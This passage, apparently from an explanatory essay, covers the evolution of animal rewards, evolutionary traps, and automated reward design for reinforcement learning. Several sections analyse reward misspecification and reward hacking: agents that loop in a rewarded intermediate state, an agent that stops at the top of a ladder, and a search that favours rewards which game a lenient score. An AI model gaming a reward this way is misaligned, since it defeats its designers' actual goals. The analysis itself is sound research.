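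Berendzen et al. (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment*, tested the explanation by using the gene-editing method CRISPR to create three separate lines of prairie voles without a working oxytocin receptor. Males and females from these lines still preferred their mates to strangers, even in variations of the test. They also behaved as parents, and the mothers gave birth to viable pups but didn't manage to nurse all of them to weaning. In *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment*, the same group calls the receptor "genetically dispensable" for forming a pair bond.

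Both sets of results can be right. A drug suddenly blocks the receptor in an adult brain that developed with it, whereas a vole that never had the receptor may develop another way of bonding. The drugs may also affect other receptors. Oxytocin could therefore still contribute to bonding in ordinary voles. But the difference between voles that pair and voles that don't can't depend only on where the receptor is found in the brain, and nobody has traced attachment to a single gene, as Li and colleagues did with the cat's indifference to sugar.

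### Simulations in which the reward evolves

Selection on animals' rewards took place over millions of years, so studies of living animals show only its results, but simulations can show it happening. *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, published by David Ackley and Michael Littman in 1991, describes an early simulation. Each agent inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network rated the agent's situation and stayed fixed for life. The action network controlled the agent's behavior, and the agent adjusted it during life to reach situations that the evaluation network rated more highly. There was no explicit fitness score, so an agent passed on its networks only by surviving and reproducing. Populations that combined evolution with learning did better than those with only one.

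Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, ran a simpler version in which it is easier to see what evolved. Their agents are discs that push themselves around a walled area looking for food. Each item of food adds 1 unit of energy, while moving and merely staying alive use energy up. An agent with little energy is more likely to die, and one with a lot is more likely to produce a child, to which it gives 40 per cent of its energy. At each step, an agent receives the reward

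r = w_food × (items eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (force of movement)

A child inherits its parent's two weights, w_food and w_act, with small random changes and an occasional large one. It inherits none of what its parent learned, and starts with a random neural network that it trains by reinforcement learning. In the first 50 agents, w_food and w_act were close to zero, so those agents had almost nothing to learn from.

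After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, almost all agents in all five runs had a positive reward for food, and it was usually large. The reward for movement was slightly negative in three runs, as expected if it worked like fatigue, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a positive reward for movement helps a newborn agent explore before it has found any food, though it may waste an adult's energy. Chance could also explain the strongly positive rewards, since the weights also drifted to extreme values when they mutated without selection. The food reward had the same sign in every run, which is good evidence of selection, but the sign of the movement reward varied.

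They then varied how easily the agents could find food:

| World | Average lifetime in steps | Evolved reward for food | Evolved reward for movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,310 | Strongly positive | Strongly positive or slightly negative |
| Larger area, food more spread out | 5,718 | Positive | Either sign, slightly lower than standard |
| Smaller area, food closer together | 120,668 | Slightly positive | No clear direction |
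| Food gathered in the centre | 74,318 | Hardly changed | Hardly changed |
| Food gathered in a place that moves | 6,794 | Strongly positive | Mostly negative in all five runs |

Kanagawa and Doya conclude that plentiful food can stop rewards from evolving, because agents survive regardless of what they find rewarding. The long lifetimes may also have contributed, by reducing the number of births on which selection could act. The population could never exceed 200, so at most about 17,000 agents can have lived in the smaller area during a run, compared with more than 200,000 in the standard one.

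The reward for a second kind of food was much less stable. One such food provided only a fifth of the normal energy, and its reward ranged from mostly negative to positive, even though eating it always helped a little. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a negative reward may keep agents from wasting time on it. Another food was poisonous and drained the agents' energy, yet in most runs they evolved a positive reward for it. They survived because their reward for normal food was larger. In both worlds, the reward for normal food became strongly positive. Selection apparently constrained the most important reward and let the others vary, much as it may have let the T1R2 gene decay in animals that had stopped eating fruit.

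### Fear of predators

A poison that drains only a little energy may be too mild to produce a stable aversion. A follow-up study, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025), introduced a deadlier threat. Prey ate food, predators ate prey, and both evolved their rewards. Two new reward weights set how rewarding it was to see a predator or a prey animal nearby, with a stronger effect at closer range. A negative weight for seeing predators would teach prey to keep away from them, which prey can't learn from being eaten because they die. The researchers treat this negative weight as fear.

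In three of the five standard runs, most prey evolved a fear of predators. In the other two, most prey found the sight of predators rewarding and the sight of other prey strongly rewarding. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that staying in groups had made individual fear less necessary. They found some support for this in one run where the population split into two lineages. Members of one formed larger groups, while members of the other were more solitary and turned away more sharply from predators. The two lineages coexisted for millions of steps, and the fearful one eventually outnumbered the other.

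When predators had bigger mouths and could catch prey more easily, prey evolved stronger fear and a stronger reward for company. With more food, the average number of predators rose from 23 to 25, the number of prey fell slightly, and most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators. With less food, more prey evolved to avoid one another, presumably because they competed for it. The result for plentiful food is the least certain, because extinctions left Kanagawa and Doya with only 5 usable runs out of 13, and populations that survive may differ from those that die out.

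They also replaced the predators with stationary pits that took 10 units of energy from an agent at each collision. In all five runs that avoided extinction, the agents evolved a positive reward for seeing a pit rather than a fear of pits. In the run the researchers examined most closely, many agents died close to the pits. Food had built up there, so an agent drawn to pits found more to eat, and some agents survived three or four collisions. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that fear evolves more readily when the danger hunts, kills and multiplies. But the pits differed from the predators in all of these ways and also had food around them, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered.

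In both simulations, the researchers gave each prey agent a sensor that identified predators from birth, so evolution only had to find the right weight for it. In a real animal, genes must also build the detector. Kanagawa and Doya chose a sensor resembling vision because it was easy to program, and note that real animals use many signals to recognise danger, including smell. Mice, for instance, flee from a dark shape that expands rapidly overhead. Genes can build a detector for this cue, although the shape may not be a hawk.

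## When reward and outcome come apart

A mouse that runs from a harmless shape overhead loses only a few seconds of feeding, so a rough cue for hawks works well enough. A rough cue is more dangerous when it attracts an animal, because the animal may repeatedly choose something harmful. This can happen suddenly, even with a cue that has worked for thousands of generations.

A migratory bird that arrives in spring has little time to choose a breeding site, and it can't observe how many chicks it would raise there. *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape* reports that these birds rely on indirect signs, such as vegetation and food supply. Birds attracted to signs that predicted breeding success raised more young, so the attraction spread. If people then change the landscape so that the same vegetation grows where nests fail, the birds will still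 find it attractive, because selection shaped the attraction when that vegetation predicted breeding success.

Biologists use the term *evolutionary trap* when the cues behind an animal's decision no longer match the outcomes that normally follow from it (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002, *Ecological and evolutionary traps*). To establish a trap, researchers must show that animals prefer the harmful option, or at least fail to avoid it, and that they survive or reproduce less well with it than with another available option (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019, *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*). An animal that does badly but has no better option is therefore not in a trap.

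Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih predict that a trap is more likely to work the more it resembles a cue that animals could rely on in the past (National Geographic, 2013).

### Beer bottles, giant eggs and street lights

In the best-known trap, males of an Australian jewel beetle species try to mate with discarded beer bottles. The males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for females, which are large, golden brown and flightless. Two biologists noticed the behaviour in Western Australia in 1981. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) suggests that the colour of the glass and the reflections from small bumps on it attracted the males and triggered the mating response. The bumps resemble the dimples on a female's wing cases.

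The researchers then placed four bottles on open ground. Within half an hour, two had attracted beetles, and a total of six males mounted them, according to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), which quotes the paper. None left until they removed it. One male elsewhere stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitalia, and a dead male covered in ants lay about an inch away. Crew adds in *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* that males ignored bottles of other shades.

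These observations show that the beetles were attracted to the bottles, but not how much this harmed the species. Gwynne and Rentz wrote only that bottles could interfere with the beetles' mating system. KUNC reports that manufacturers later removed the bumps and so freed the beetles, as do Robertson and Blumstein, but neither account cites a source.

A beer bottle may appeal to male beetles partly because it is much bigger than any female. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the modern study of animal behaviour, described several cases in which animals preferred an exaggerated imitation to the real thing. Oystercatchers tried to sit on an artificial egg far larger than their own, and herring gull chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a parent's head. Biologists call such an object a *supernormal stimulus*. Selection favours chicks that peck at their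 parent's bill rather than at a leaf or a stone. It doesn't stop them from pecking at something redder and thinner than any bill, because chicks in the wild never meet such a thing.

Modern materials can have the same effect by accident. Many aquatic insects recognise water by the polarised light it reflects, and some roads and buildings polarise light more strongly than streams do. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* describes insects laying their eggs on these surfaces, where the eggs die.

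Newly hatched sea turtles find the ocean by the moonlight glowing over it and reflecting off its surface. Street lamps and buildings are brighter, so hatchlings near a town may crawl inland, where they die from exhaustion, dehydration, predators or human activity. Florida's wildlife agency has promoted shaded lights and lamps with long wavelengths that turtles can't see, and more than 80 coastal municipalities have adopted its recommendations. Robertson and Blumstein report a hundredfold increase in green turtle nests, but they also credit other conservation work, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of the lights alone.

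### Which traps involve reward

None of these cases requires the animal to learn from reward. A hatchling crawls towards light the first time it leaves the nest, and the male beetle's mating response seems to follow directly from what he sees. These cases show that an inborn response can persist after the conditions that made it useful are gone. To provide evidence about reward, a case has to show the animal changing its behaviour to get more of the cue, as rats do when they run a maze for saccharin.

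The Cape gannet, a seabird, may be an example from the wild. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) describes gannets that learn to follow fishing boats and eat the fish thrown overboard. These fish are an easy meal for adults but unsuitable food for chicks. The review argues that the birds are unlikely to stop, because they would have to learn to avoid something that seems rewarding. In this case learning leads the birds into the trap, and faster learners would fall into it sooner.

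The size of the problem is uncertain. Researchers who fitted gannets with radar detectors recorded fewer meetings with fishing boats than they expected (*Radar detectors carried by Cape gannets reveal surprisingly few fishing vessel encounters*). Food from people is also not always harmful. In *The most common diet results in low reproduction in a generalist seabird*, gull pairs that ate more household refuse and discarded fish raised heavier chicks than pairs that ate more shellfish.

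The fish rewards the gannet at once, but any harm to a chick's growth appears over weeks and has many possible causes. Some animals never encounter the consequences of their choices. A female frog often leaves the pond after laying her eggs, so she can't discover that it dried up before her tadpoles matured. An animal whose food has always varied in quality may treat a series of bad meals as ordinary bad luck. In each case, the animal may be learning well from the signals it gets.

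*The evolution of personality disorders* points out that the appetite for sugar and fat that once led people to game and fruit now leads them to fast food and pastries. This clearly harms their health, but it may not meet Robertson and Blumstein's test, which concerns survival and reproduction, because much of the illness comes after people have had their children. Contraception separates reward from reproduction more directly, since it prevents births but leaves the pleasure of sex intact. Drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine levels in the brain without any food or mate. Because they bypass the senses, even a perfectly accurate sense of taste would not protect against them.

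### Rewarding a means as an end

A designer can also create a trap by rewarding a step towards the outcome as well as the outcome itself. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analysed how much harm this can do. They call an outcome that a person wants for its own sake a terminal goal, and a step towards it an instrumental goal. The reward function should cover the terminal goal, while the value function gives the instrumental goal its importance, as it does for the branch next to a fig. A reward function that also rewards reaching the branch mixes reward with value, which they call *conflation*.

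Let r be the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and let r̂ be the proxy the agent learns from. The proxy conflates reward and value if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V∗

for some positive number c, some constant k and some β greater than 0 and no greater than 1. V∗ is the value of each state if the agent follows the best policy for r. The numbers c and k allow for changes of scale, since doubling every reward or adding 5 to each one doesn't change which policy is best. β is the degree of conflation. At a β close to 0, the proxy is almost the true reward, and at 1 it is equivalent to paying the agent the value of every state it visits.

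Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step, without discounting. The value of a state is therefore the expected sum of rewards from that state onwards, after subtracting the best achievable average from each reward.

Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. If it tries to move, it reaches an intermediate state with probability ε and otherwise remains where it is. The intermediate state has a reward of −1. From there, the agent can stay or move on to the goal, which has a reward of M. After the goal, it always returns to the common state.

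Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/100. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. Its average reward is (20 − 1)/102, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible. Now suppose the proxy gives 1 at the intermediate state instead of −1, and is correct everywhere else. The same cycle has an average proxy reward of (20 + 1)/102, or about 0.21 per step, but staying at the intermediate state gives a proxy reward of 1 at every step. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore go there and never leave, and its true reward will be −1 per step, the worst possible.

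The proxy still gives 20 times as much reward for the goal as for the intermediate state. The agent stays in the intermediate state because it can collect the smaller reward there at every step, while it can reach the goal only about once in 102 steps. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 for the intermediate state would make staying there the better choice.

The degree of conflation, β, is only about 0.10 in this example. If the common state has a value of 0, the goal has a value of about 19.8 and the intermediate state about 18.6, because an agent there is one step from the goal. Nine tenths of the reward of −1 plus one tenth of the value of 18.6 is nearly 1, so even this small share of value turns the penalty into a positive signal. The agent already prefers to stay when β is about 0.06.

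Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises this result to any minimum degree of conflation β∗ above 0. If the proxy always conflates reward and value by at least β∗, M is large enough, and ε is small enough, then every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has an average true reward of −1. The proof uses M > 9/β∗² and ε < β∗/3, so a β∗ of 0.1 would require M to exceed 900, but the calculation with M = 20 shows that much smaller rewards can be enough.

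The theorem covers only this three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures in environments with two properties:

- Some states offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their true reward is well below average.

They illustrate these conditions with an imaginary AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Resisting the urge to wash one's hands for a minute is a step towards recovery. The therapist can earn the reward for a cure only once per patient, because a cured patient no longer needs it. If it also earns a reward for each short period of resistance, it may keep assigning short periods and never move on to longer ones. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives a real case from a video game, in which an agent with a reward learned from human choices climbed a ladder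 on the way to a key and stopped at the top.

Marklund and colleagues concede that their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real reward functions. A proxy may reward some means too much and ignore others, so it won't be a simple mixture of r and V∗. But the three-state calculation doesn't depend on that definition, because it needs only a proxy that gives enough reward for waiting in the wrong place.

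Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because it rewards the agent only for moving to a state with higher potential. An agent that stayed at the intermediate state would get no bonus and would still lose 1 at every step.

### Why the same reward can help one agent and ruin another

In the boxes experiment, rewarding the agent for opening boxes helped it get more food, although opening a box is only a means to eating. The effect of such a reward depends on the learner and its environment, which is why this finding seems to conflict with Marklund and colleagues' result. The three-state world is simple enough to show both effects with the same proxy.

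Suppose an agent plans only one step ahead. With the true reward, it never tries to leave the common state, because the only other state it can foresee has a reward of -1. With the proxy, it tries to reach the intermediate state, which now has a higher reward than the common state. Once there, it moves on, because moving on gives a reward of 20 and staying gives 1. The proxy therefore leads the agent to follow the best policy even though it plans only one step ahead.

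An agent that plans two steps ahead doesn't need this help. It can see the goal beyond the intermediate state, so it already follows the best policy with the true reward. With the proxy, it reaches the intermediate state and calculates that staying for one step and then moving on would bring 1 + 20 = 21, while moving on immediately would bring 20 and then 0 in the common state. It therefore stays, makes the same calculation at the next step, and stays again.

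| How far the agent plans | True average with the true reward | True average with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0 | 0.19 |
| Two steps or more | 0.19 | −1 |

An improvement in the agent has turned a helpful reward into a disastrous one. The foraging experiments on planning depth didn't test this case.

A change in the environment can also make the proxy harmful, even if the agent hasn't changed. Suppose the agent at first can't stay at the intermediate state and has to continue to the goal. The proxy is then harmless however far the agent plans, because the cycle is the best policy under either reward. An outer search in this world would reveal no problem with the proxy, and for a short-sighted agent it would select the proxy over the true reward. If it later becomes possible to stay at the intermediate state, an agent that plans two steps ahead will do so. Metoyer's agents failed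 in a similar way when they gained an action that had not existed during the search.

The boxes experiment left less room for this failure, because no box stayed half-open long enough for the agent to collect the reward by waiting beside it. The search had also rejected rewards that led agents to open boxes and neglect the food.

So a reward for a means is most useful to a weak learner in the conditions where the outer process tested it. Its success there is little evidence that it will work for a learner that plans better, or in a world with a new way to obtain the reward.

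### Limits on a misleading reward

Animals have several safeguards against pursuing one reward indefinitely. The most familiar is satiety, which makes food less rewarding as an animal eats. A similar rule would prevent most of the damage in the three-state example. Suppose the proxy reward at the intermediate state starts at 1, halves with each step the agent stays, and recovers after it leaves. The policy that maximizes the proxy then spends three steps there before moving on to the goal. Its true average is about 0.16 per step, compared with 0.19 for an agent that never delays and −1 for one that never leaves.

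Satiety limits an appetite only if it responds to what is being consumed. If fullness depends on energy intake, it may do little to limit an appetite for a calorie-free sweetener.

Competing drives are another limit, because an animal that also gets thirsty, tired or frightened will usually leave even a very attractive source of food. But the drives have to be balanced. In the simulation with food and water, when the reward for relieving thirst was too large, agents kept drinking when they should have been eating. The beetle on the bottle stayed while ants bit him, so whatever response he had to injury was too weak to make him leave.

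A second signal can also correct the first if it is closer to the outcome. The mice that initially liked glucose and artificial sweetener equally soon preferred glucose, because their guts responded differently to the two. Nausea can similarly correct an animal's taste for something poisonous, and many animals quickly learn to avoid a taste that preceded it. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* cites the northern quoll, an Australian marsupial that eats cane toads. A large toad can kill it, but a quoll that survives a small one may afterwards avoid toads of any size. An animal can learn this way only if it survives its first mistake and its body detects the harm, so a gannet couldn't learn from nausea that its chicks were growing poorly.

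### Correction by selection

If learning can't correct a misleading reward, selection may eventually do so, but only after some animals have been misled and left fewer descendants. *Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?* gives the example of a lethal chemical that only individuals with a certain mutation can break down. The mutation becomes common because the others die.

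An invented example suggests how large the losses can be. Suppose that in a population of 10,000 animals, 9,900 are attracted to a new trap and leave an average of 0.5 descendants each, while the other 100 ignore it and leave 1.1. After eight generations, about 250 animals remain, a loss of more than 97 per cent, and most of them ignore the trap. The population returns to its original size about 48 generations after the start. If none of the animals had ignored the trap at first, the population would have halved every generation until a useful mutation appeared or the last animal died.

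Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that a population caught in a trap can become too small to recover before it adapts. Robertson and Blumstein report that traps wiped out one population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly and one of the last two populations of the Be'er Sheva fringe-fingered lizard, whose predators gained perches when people planted trees. They also found that about half of the 100 species with well-documented traps were threatened, a higher proportion than among birds, mammals or amphibians generally, though they acknowledge that this may partly reflect biologists' interest in rare species.

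Changing the cue can be much faster than waiting for the animals to change. Three families of aquatic insects had been laying eggs on solar panels, and adding a white grid to the panels almost eliminated the attraction. Robertson and Blumstein recommend such measures partly because they give a population more time to learn or evolve.

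## Letting an algorithm search for the reward

Natural selection corrects a misleading reward slowly and through many deaths, whereas an engineer can discard a reward function after one bad training run and try another. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 of them in one small grid world, which would be impractical if each attempt took hours of training. Later researchers have searched with far fewer attempts. Some evolve new reward functions from successful ones, some calculate which small change to the reward would help, and some have a language model write the reward.

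### Breeding reward functions

Genetic programming breeds small computer programs by altering and recombining those that score well. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used it in the grid where a thirsty agent can't eat. Each program computed a reward from facts about the agent's situation. When the programs could use only hunger and thirst, the agent reached higher fitness with the best one than with the best reward function from Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search, which had tried only certain values for each reward.

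Programs that could also use the agent's position did slightly better. Food and water always lie in corners, so a reward for being in any corner might help, even though no single corner has food in every lifetime. Adding as many as four random inputs slowed the search only a little. These are early results from a very small world, but they suggest that a designer doesn't have to know in advance which facts the reward should depend on.

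In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) evolved rewards for agents that live in groups. In a game called Cleanup, five agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean up waste, which earns no points. Agents that learned only from their own points scored a total of about zero.

The researchers then gave each agent an additional reward from a small neural network, whose inputs were the points that all five players had recently received. When every agent had its own network, and networks were selected by that agent's points, the group did no better than before. Next, all five players in a game shared one network, and networks were selected by the group's total points, while the agents' policies still competed on individual points. The agents then learned to cooperate, and scored about as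 well as agents with a hand-designed dislike of inequality. The networks that evolved in Cleanup mainly rewarded an agent when others received points.

### Following a gradient

If the agent's learning rule is a smooth formula, an algorithm can calculate how a small change in the reward would alter what the agent learns, and so how well it performs, without having to try the change as evolution does. *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) does this by working backwards through an agent's life, from its fitness to its choices, then to its value estimates, and then to its rewards. In the food-and-water grid, the method nearly matched the exhaustive search after somewhat more than 100 lifetimes, which took minutes.

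They also tested an obvious shortcut, rewarding the agent with the value of each state it visits. This is the extreme case of Marklund and colleagues' conflation, with β equal to 1. In a simple grid with one goal, the agent did no better than with random negative rewards. It spent most of its time at a square that wasn't the goal, and Dabney and Barto suggest it had found a loop of rewarding states.

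Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, applied the gradient approach to agents controlled by neural networks. The agent's reward is the game score plus λ times a learned reward. Let θ be the numbers that determine its policy, η the numbers that determine the learned reward, and J the designer's objective, which is the expected discounted game score. The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, meaning how fast one quantity changes as another increases. Each round goes as follows:

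1. The agent plays an episode with its current policy.
2. The algorithm changes the policy to increase the combined reward: θ′ = θ + α∇θ J_combined. Actions that preceded a high total become more likely.
3. It calculates how θ′ would have differed if η had been slightly different. Changing the reward for an event changes the total that followed each earlier action, and therefore how strongly step 2 reinforced that action.
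4. It calculates how J changes with θ′, and multiplies the two results: ∇η J = ∇θ′ J × ∇η θ′.
5. It moves η a small distance in the direction that increases J, and the next round begins with the new policy and the new reward.

The learned reward affects the policy in step 2, but only the game score counts in step 4. Strictly, step 4 requires an episode played with the new policy. To save time, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episode and weight each action by how much more or less likely the new policy is to choose it than the old one.

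Suppose an agent goes left or right, and only going left scores a point. Its probability of going left is 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 when θ is 0. The learned reward for going left, η, also starts at 0, and α and λ are both 1. On average, step 2 raises θ to 0.25 and the probability of going left to 0.562. If η had been 0.1, θ would have risen to 0.275 and the probability would have been about 0.006 higher, so the algorithm increases η. If η were a reward for going right, increasing it would lower the probability of going left, so the algorithm would reduce it.

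Zheng and colleagues tried the method on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. Adding the learned reward improved performance on most of their test domains. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they tried several settings for the learned reward and plotted the best results, while the baseline agent kept its standard settings.

In the method's basic form, every gradient of J is zero when the agent scores nothing, so the gradients don't show which reward would have led to a first success. Dabney and Barto had the same problem, and took a small random step whenever a lifetime ended with no fitness. The calculation also covers only one policy update. In the boxes experiment, practising on empty boxes helped the agent thousands of steps later, and the calculation would leave out that benefit when evaluating the reward.

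Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, extended the calculation to a whole lifetime. As in Singh and colleagues' search, only the reward function carries over from one lifetime to the next. Tracing a reward's effect through thousands of updates would take too much computation, so the algorithm traces it through a limited number and uses a second network to estimate the score for the rest of the agent's life. The reward function is a network with memory that receives the agent's entire history. In one test world, an invisible goal stays in the same place for all 200 episodes of a lifetime. A good reward has to lead the agent to unvisited places until it finds the goal, and then make it return there in every later episode. Zheng and colleagues report that learned rewards can encourage this kind of exploration and can also prepare an agent for changes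 in its task.

A reward function that depends on the agent's whole lifetime history does some of the learning itself, so the researchers class their method with others that learn how an agent should update itself. A 2025 paper in *Nature* on discovered reinforcement learning algorithms takes that approach further by searching over the learning rule, which determines how an agent uses its rewards, and not only over the rewards.

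### Language models that write rewards

Gradient methods need a reward function with adjustable parameters and a differentiable learning process. Language models can instead write rewards as ordinary code and revise them using only the results of training. Eureka (2023) established this approach. It gives a language model the code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and the model writes a batch of reward functions. Eureka trains an agent with each one, then gives the model the results of the best one to use in writing the next batch.

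Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, note that Eureka keeps only the best reward from the latest batch, so one bad batch can lose earlier progress. Their system, R²E, keeps the five best rewards found so far. It uses separate prompts to ask the language model for rewards unlike the best ones, cautious adjustments to the best one, and combinations of two good ones. Early batches are mostly new ideas, and later ones are mostly refinements. A search has five batches of 16 rewards, so it trains 80 policies.

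They compared R²E with Eureka and two later methods on 14 simulated robot tasks, using the same language model for all of them. One baseline gave a reward only for completing the task, the counterpart of a fitness-based reward. On opening a cabinet drawer, that baseline scored 0.00, the benchmark's reward written by human experts 0.12, Eureka 0.38 and R²E 1.00. On turning an object in a robot hand with many joints, the scores were 0.05, 6.94, 4.93 and 8.96 in the same order, so Eureka did worse than the experts' reward in this rerun.

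Chang and colleagues also average the scores from six of the tasks, on a scale where the completion-only reward gets 0 and the expert's reward gets 1. R²E averages 2.49, compared with 2.15 for RF-Agent, the next-best method, and 1.46 for Eureka. Most of R²E's lead comes from the cabinet task, where the expert's reward worked so badly that a perfect result scores 8.1. Without that task, the averages are 1.36, 1.26 and 1.13.

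R²E finds reward functions that reward progress towards the outcome, as the winning reward in the boxes experiment did. In one task, two robot hands have to lift a pot by its handles. The final reward function gives at most 2.2 per step for holding both handles, and about 5 when the pot is also at rest in the right place. The agent keeps the reward for holding the handles while it lifts, so it has no reason to stop halfway. By contrast, the agent in Marklund and colleagues' three-state world had to give up the reward for the means in order to reach the goal.

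A search took between 46 minutes and 12 hours on four consumer graphics cards. The language model cost less than 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per task, so nearly all the expense is in training the policies. But the choice of language model still greatly affects the score. On the object-turning task, R²E scored 0.56 with a small coding model and 9.63 with GPT-5.4.

In both systems the language model itself never changes and can improve only by reading about earlier attempts. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, instead train the model that proposes the rewards. In their method, DERL, a small language model combines a few ready-made signals into a formula rather than writing free-form code. For tasks in a simulated household, g₁ is 1 if the agent completes the task, and g₂, g₃ and g₄ measure how well the agent's actions match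 the labels it gives them in the first, middle and last third of an attempt. One formula the model wrote was g₁ + g₂g₃/2 − g₄/3.

At each outer step, the proposer writes eight formulas, and each formula is used to train a separate policy. The policies then attempt validation tasks they haven't trained on, and their success rates serve as the proposer's reward. The proposer becomes more likely to write the formulas that did better than the others in their group.

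Cheng and colleagues tested two versions. DERL-base searches for one formula to use throughout training. DERL-full searches for a formula for each stage, and each stage starts from the best policy of the previous one. The table shows success rates in the household simulation, ALFWorld, and in ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simple science experiments in text. RLVMR is an earlier method with a hand-designed reward.

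| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new task types | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion only | 76.6% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Average of the four signals | 88.1% | 30.5% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| RLVMR | 89.1% | 56.3% | 46.9% | 26.5% |
| DERL-base | 91.0% | 65.0% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| DERL-full | 91.8% | 76.4% | 98.2% | 31.3% |

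DERL-base's lead over RLVMR on familiar tasks is small enough to be chance, but its lead on new types of task is more convincing. DERL-full's jump to 98.2 per cent in ScienceWorld suggests that an agent needs different rewards at different stages of its learning. This fits Sorg and colleagues' finding that the best reward depends on the learner.

Each final policy trained for no longer than its competitors, but the search for its reward required additional training. For ALFWorld, DERL-base first trained 128 policies for 40 epochs each, about 51 times as much training as the final policy received. DERL-full's search was equivalent to eight full training runs.

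To check that the extra computing power wasn't responsible for the gains, Cheng and colleagues gave three kinds of proposer the same number of attempts on grade-school mathematics problems. The best reward from the trained proposer led to 79.2 per cent correct answers, compared with 77.2 per cent for GPT-4o prompted to improve on earlier formulas and 76.5 per cent for random formulas. Rewarding correct answers alone gave 75.8 per cent. So training the proposer helped, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and R²E's results with different models suggest that a newer model might do better.

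### Whether a found reward works elsewhere

A reward that took 128 training runs to find is more useful if it can also train other agents. Zheng and colleagues argue that rewards should transfer better than policies, because a reward captures what the agent should achieve and a policy captures how. Suppose a robot's controls for left and right are swapped. A copied policy will steer it away from its target, but a reward for reaching the target still applies, and the robot can use it to learn the new controls. This learning takes time, whereas a copied policy works immediately if nothing has changed.

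They report that their learned rewards transferred to worlds where actions had different effects and to agents with different learning algorithms, while transferred policies performed poorly under such changes. The experiments used small grids built for the purpose, so they show that this kind of transfer is possible rather than that it is usual.

In DERL's test on new types of task, the search and the final training used four of ALFWorld's six types of household task, and the trained policy then attempted the other two. The policy generalised, but the reward never had to train an agent on the new types. It did have to train a fresh policy, which started from the same language model as the policies in the search. In ScienceWorld, DERL-full's advantage over DERL-base almost disappeared on new types of task, where they scored 31.3 and 30.1 per cent. Chang and colleagues ran a new search for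 each of their 14 tasks, so their results don't show whether a reward found for one task can train an agent on another.

### How a search can overfit its score

All of these methods risk the winner's curse, in which a reward ranks first partly by luck. Metoyer suspected this had happened in his own search. During a search in ALFWorld, DERL's proposer wrote the same formula three times in one step, and the resulting policies scored 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879. Cheng and colleagues note that this variation is small compared with the difference between rewards that work and rewards that fail. But it is large compared with the differences among rewards that work. In the same search, the formula g₁ + g₂g₃/2 − g₄/3 scored 0.859 at one step and 0.898 two steps later, when it ranked first in its group.

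The effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose 80 reward functions are equally good, each with a true success rate of 0.88, and the measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.015. The highest of the 80 scores will be about 0.916 on average, nearly four percentage points above the true rate. Training new policies with the winning reward function corrects the reported figure, but the winner may still be no better than the runners-up. Cheng and colleagues retrain and use separate test tasks, and Chang and colleagues retrain with five random seeds.

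A search can also favour rewards that suit only the tasks or learners it used. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by pairing each reward network with many different policies, so that it couldn't succeed by suiting one group of players. Cheng and colleagues found that average scores on both the validation and test tasks rose during the search, and concluded that the proposer wasn't overfitting the validation tasks. That conclusion is reasonable for a search with at most 16 steps and a handful of signals to combine, but a longer search over free-form code would have more opportunity to overfit.

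Testing on new tasks can't reveal an error in the score if those tasks are scored the same way. One of DERL's signals for mathematics checks whether the right answer appears anywhere in the model's output. Cheng and colleagues used a stricter check as the outer score. If they had used the lenient one, the search could have favoured rewards that trained the model to list dozens of possible answers, which would have raised both the validation and test scores.

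### What the designer still has to specify

Chang and colleagues say they aim for fully autonomous reward design, but people wrote the task descriptions, chose the variables that a reward could use and defined the measure of success. One of R²E's prompts also tells the language model to avoid rewards that agents could hack. The measure of success matters most of these inputs, because the search keeps any reward that raises it.

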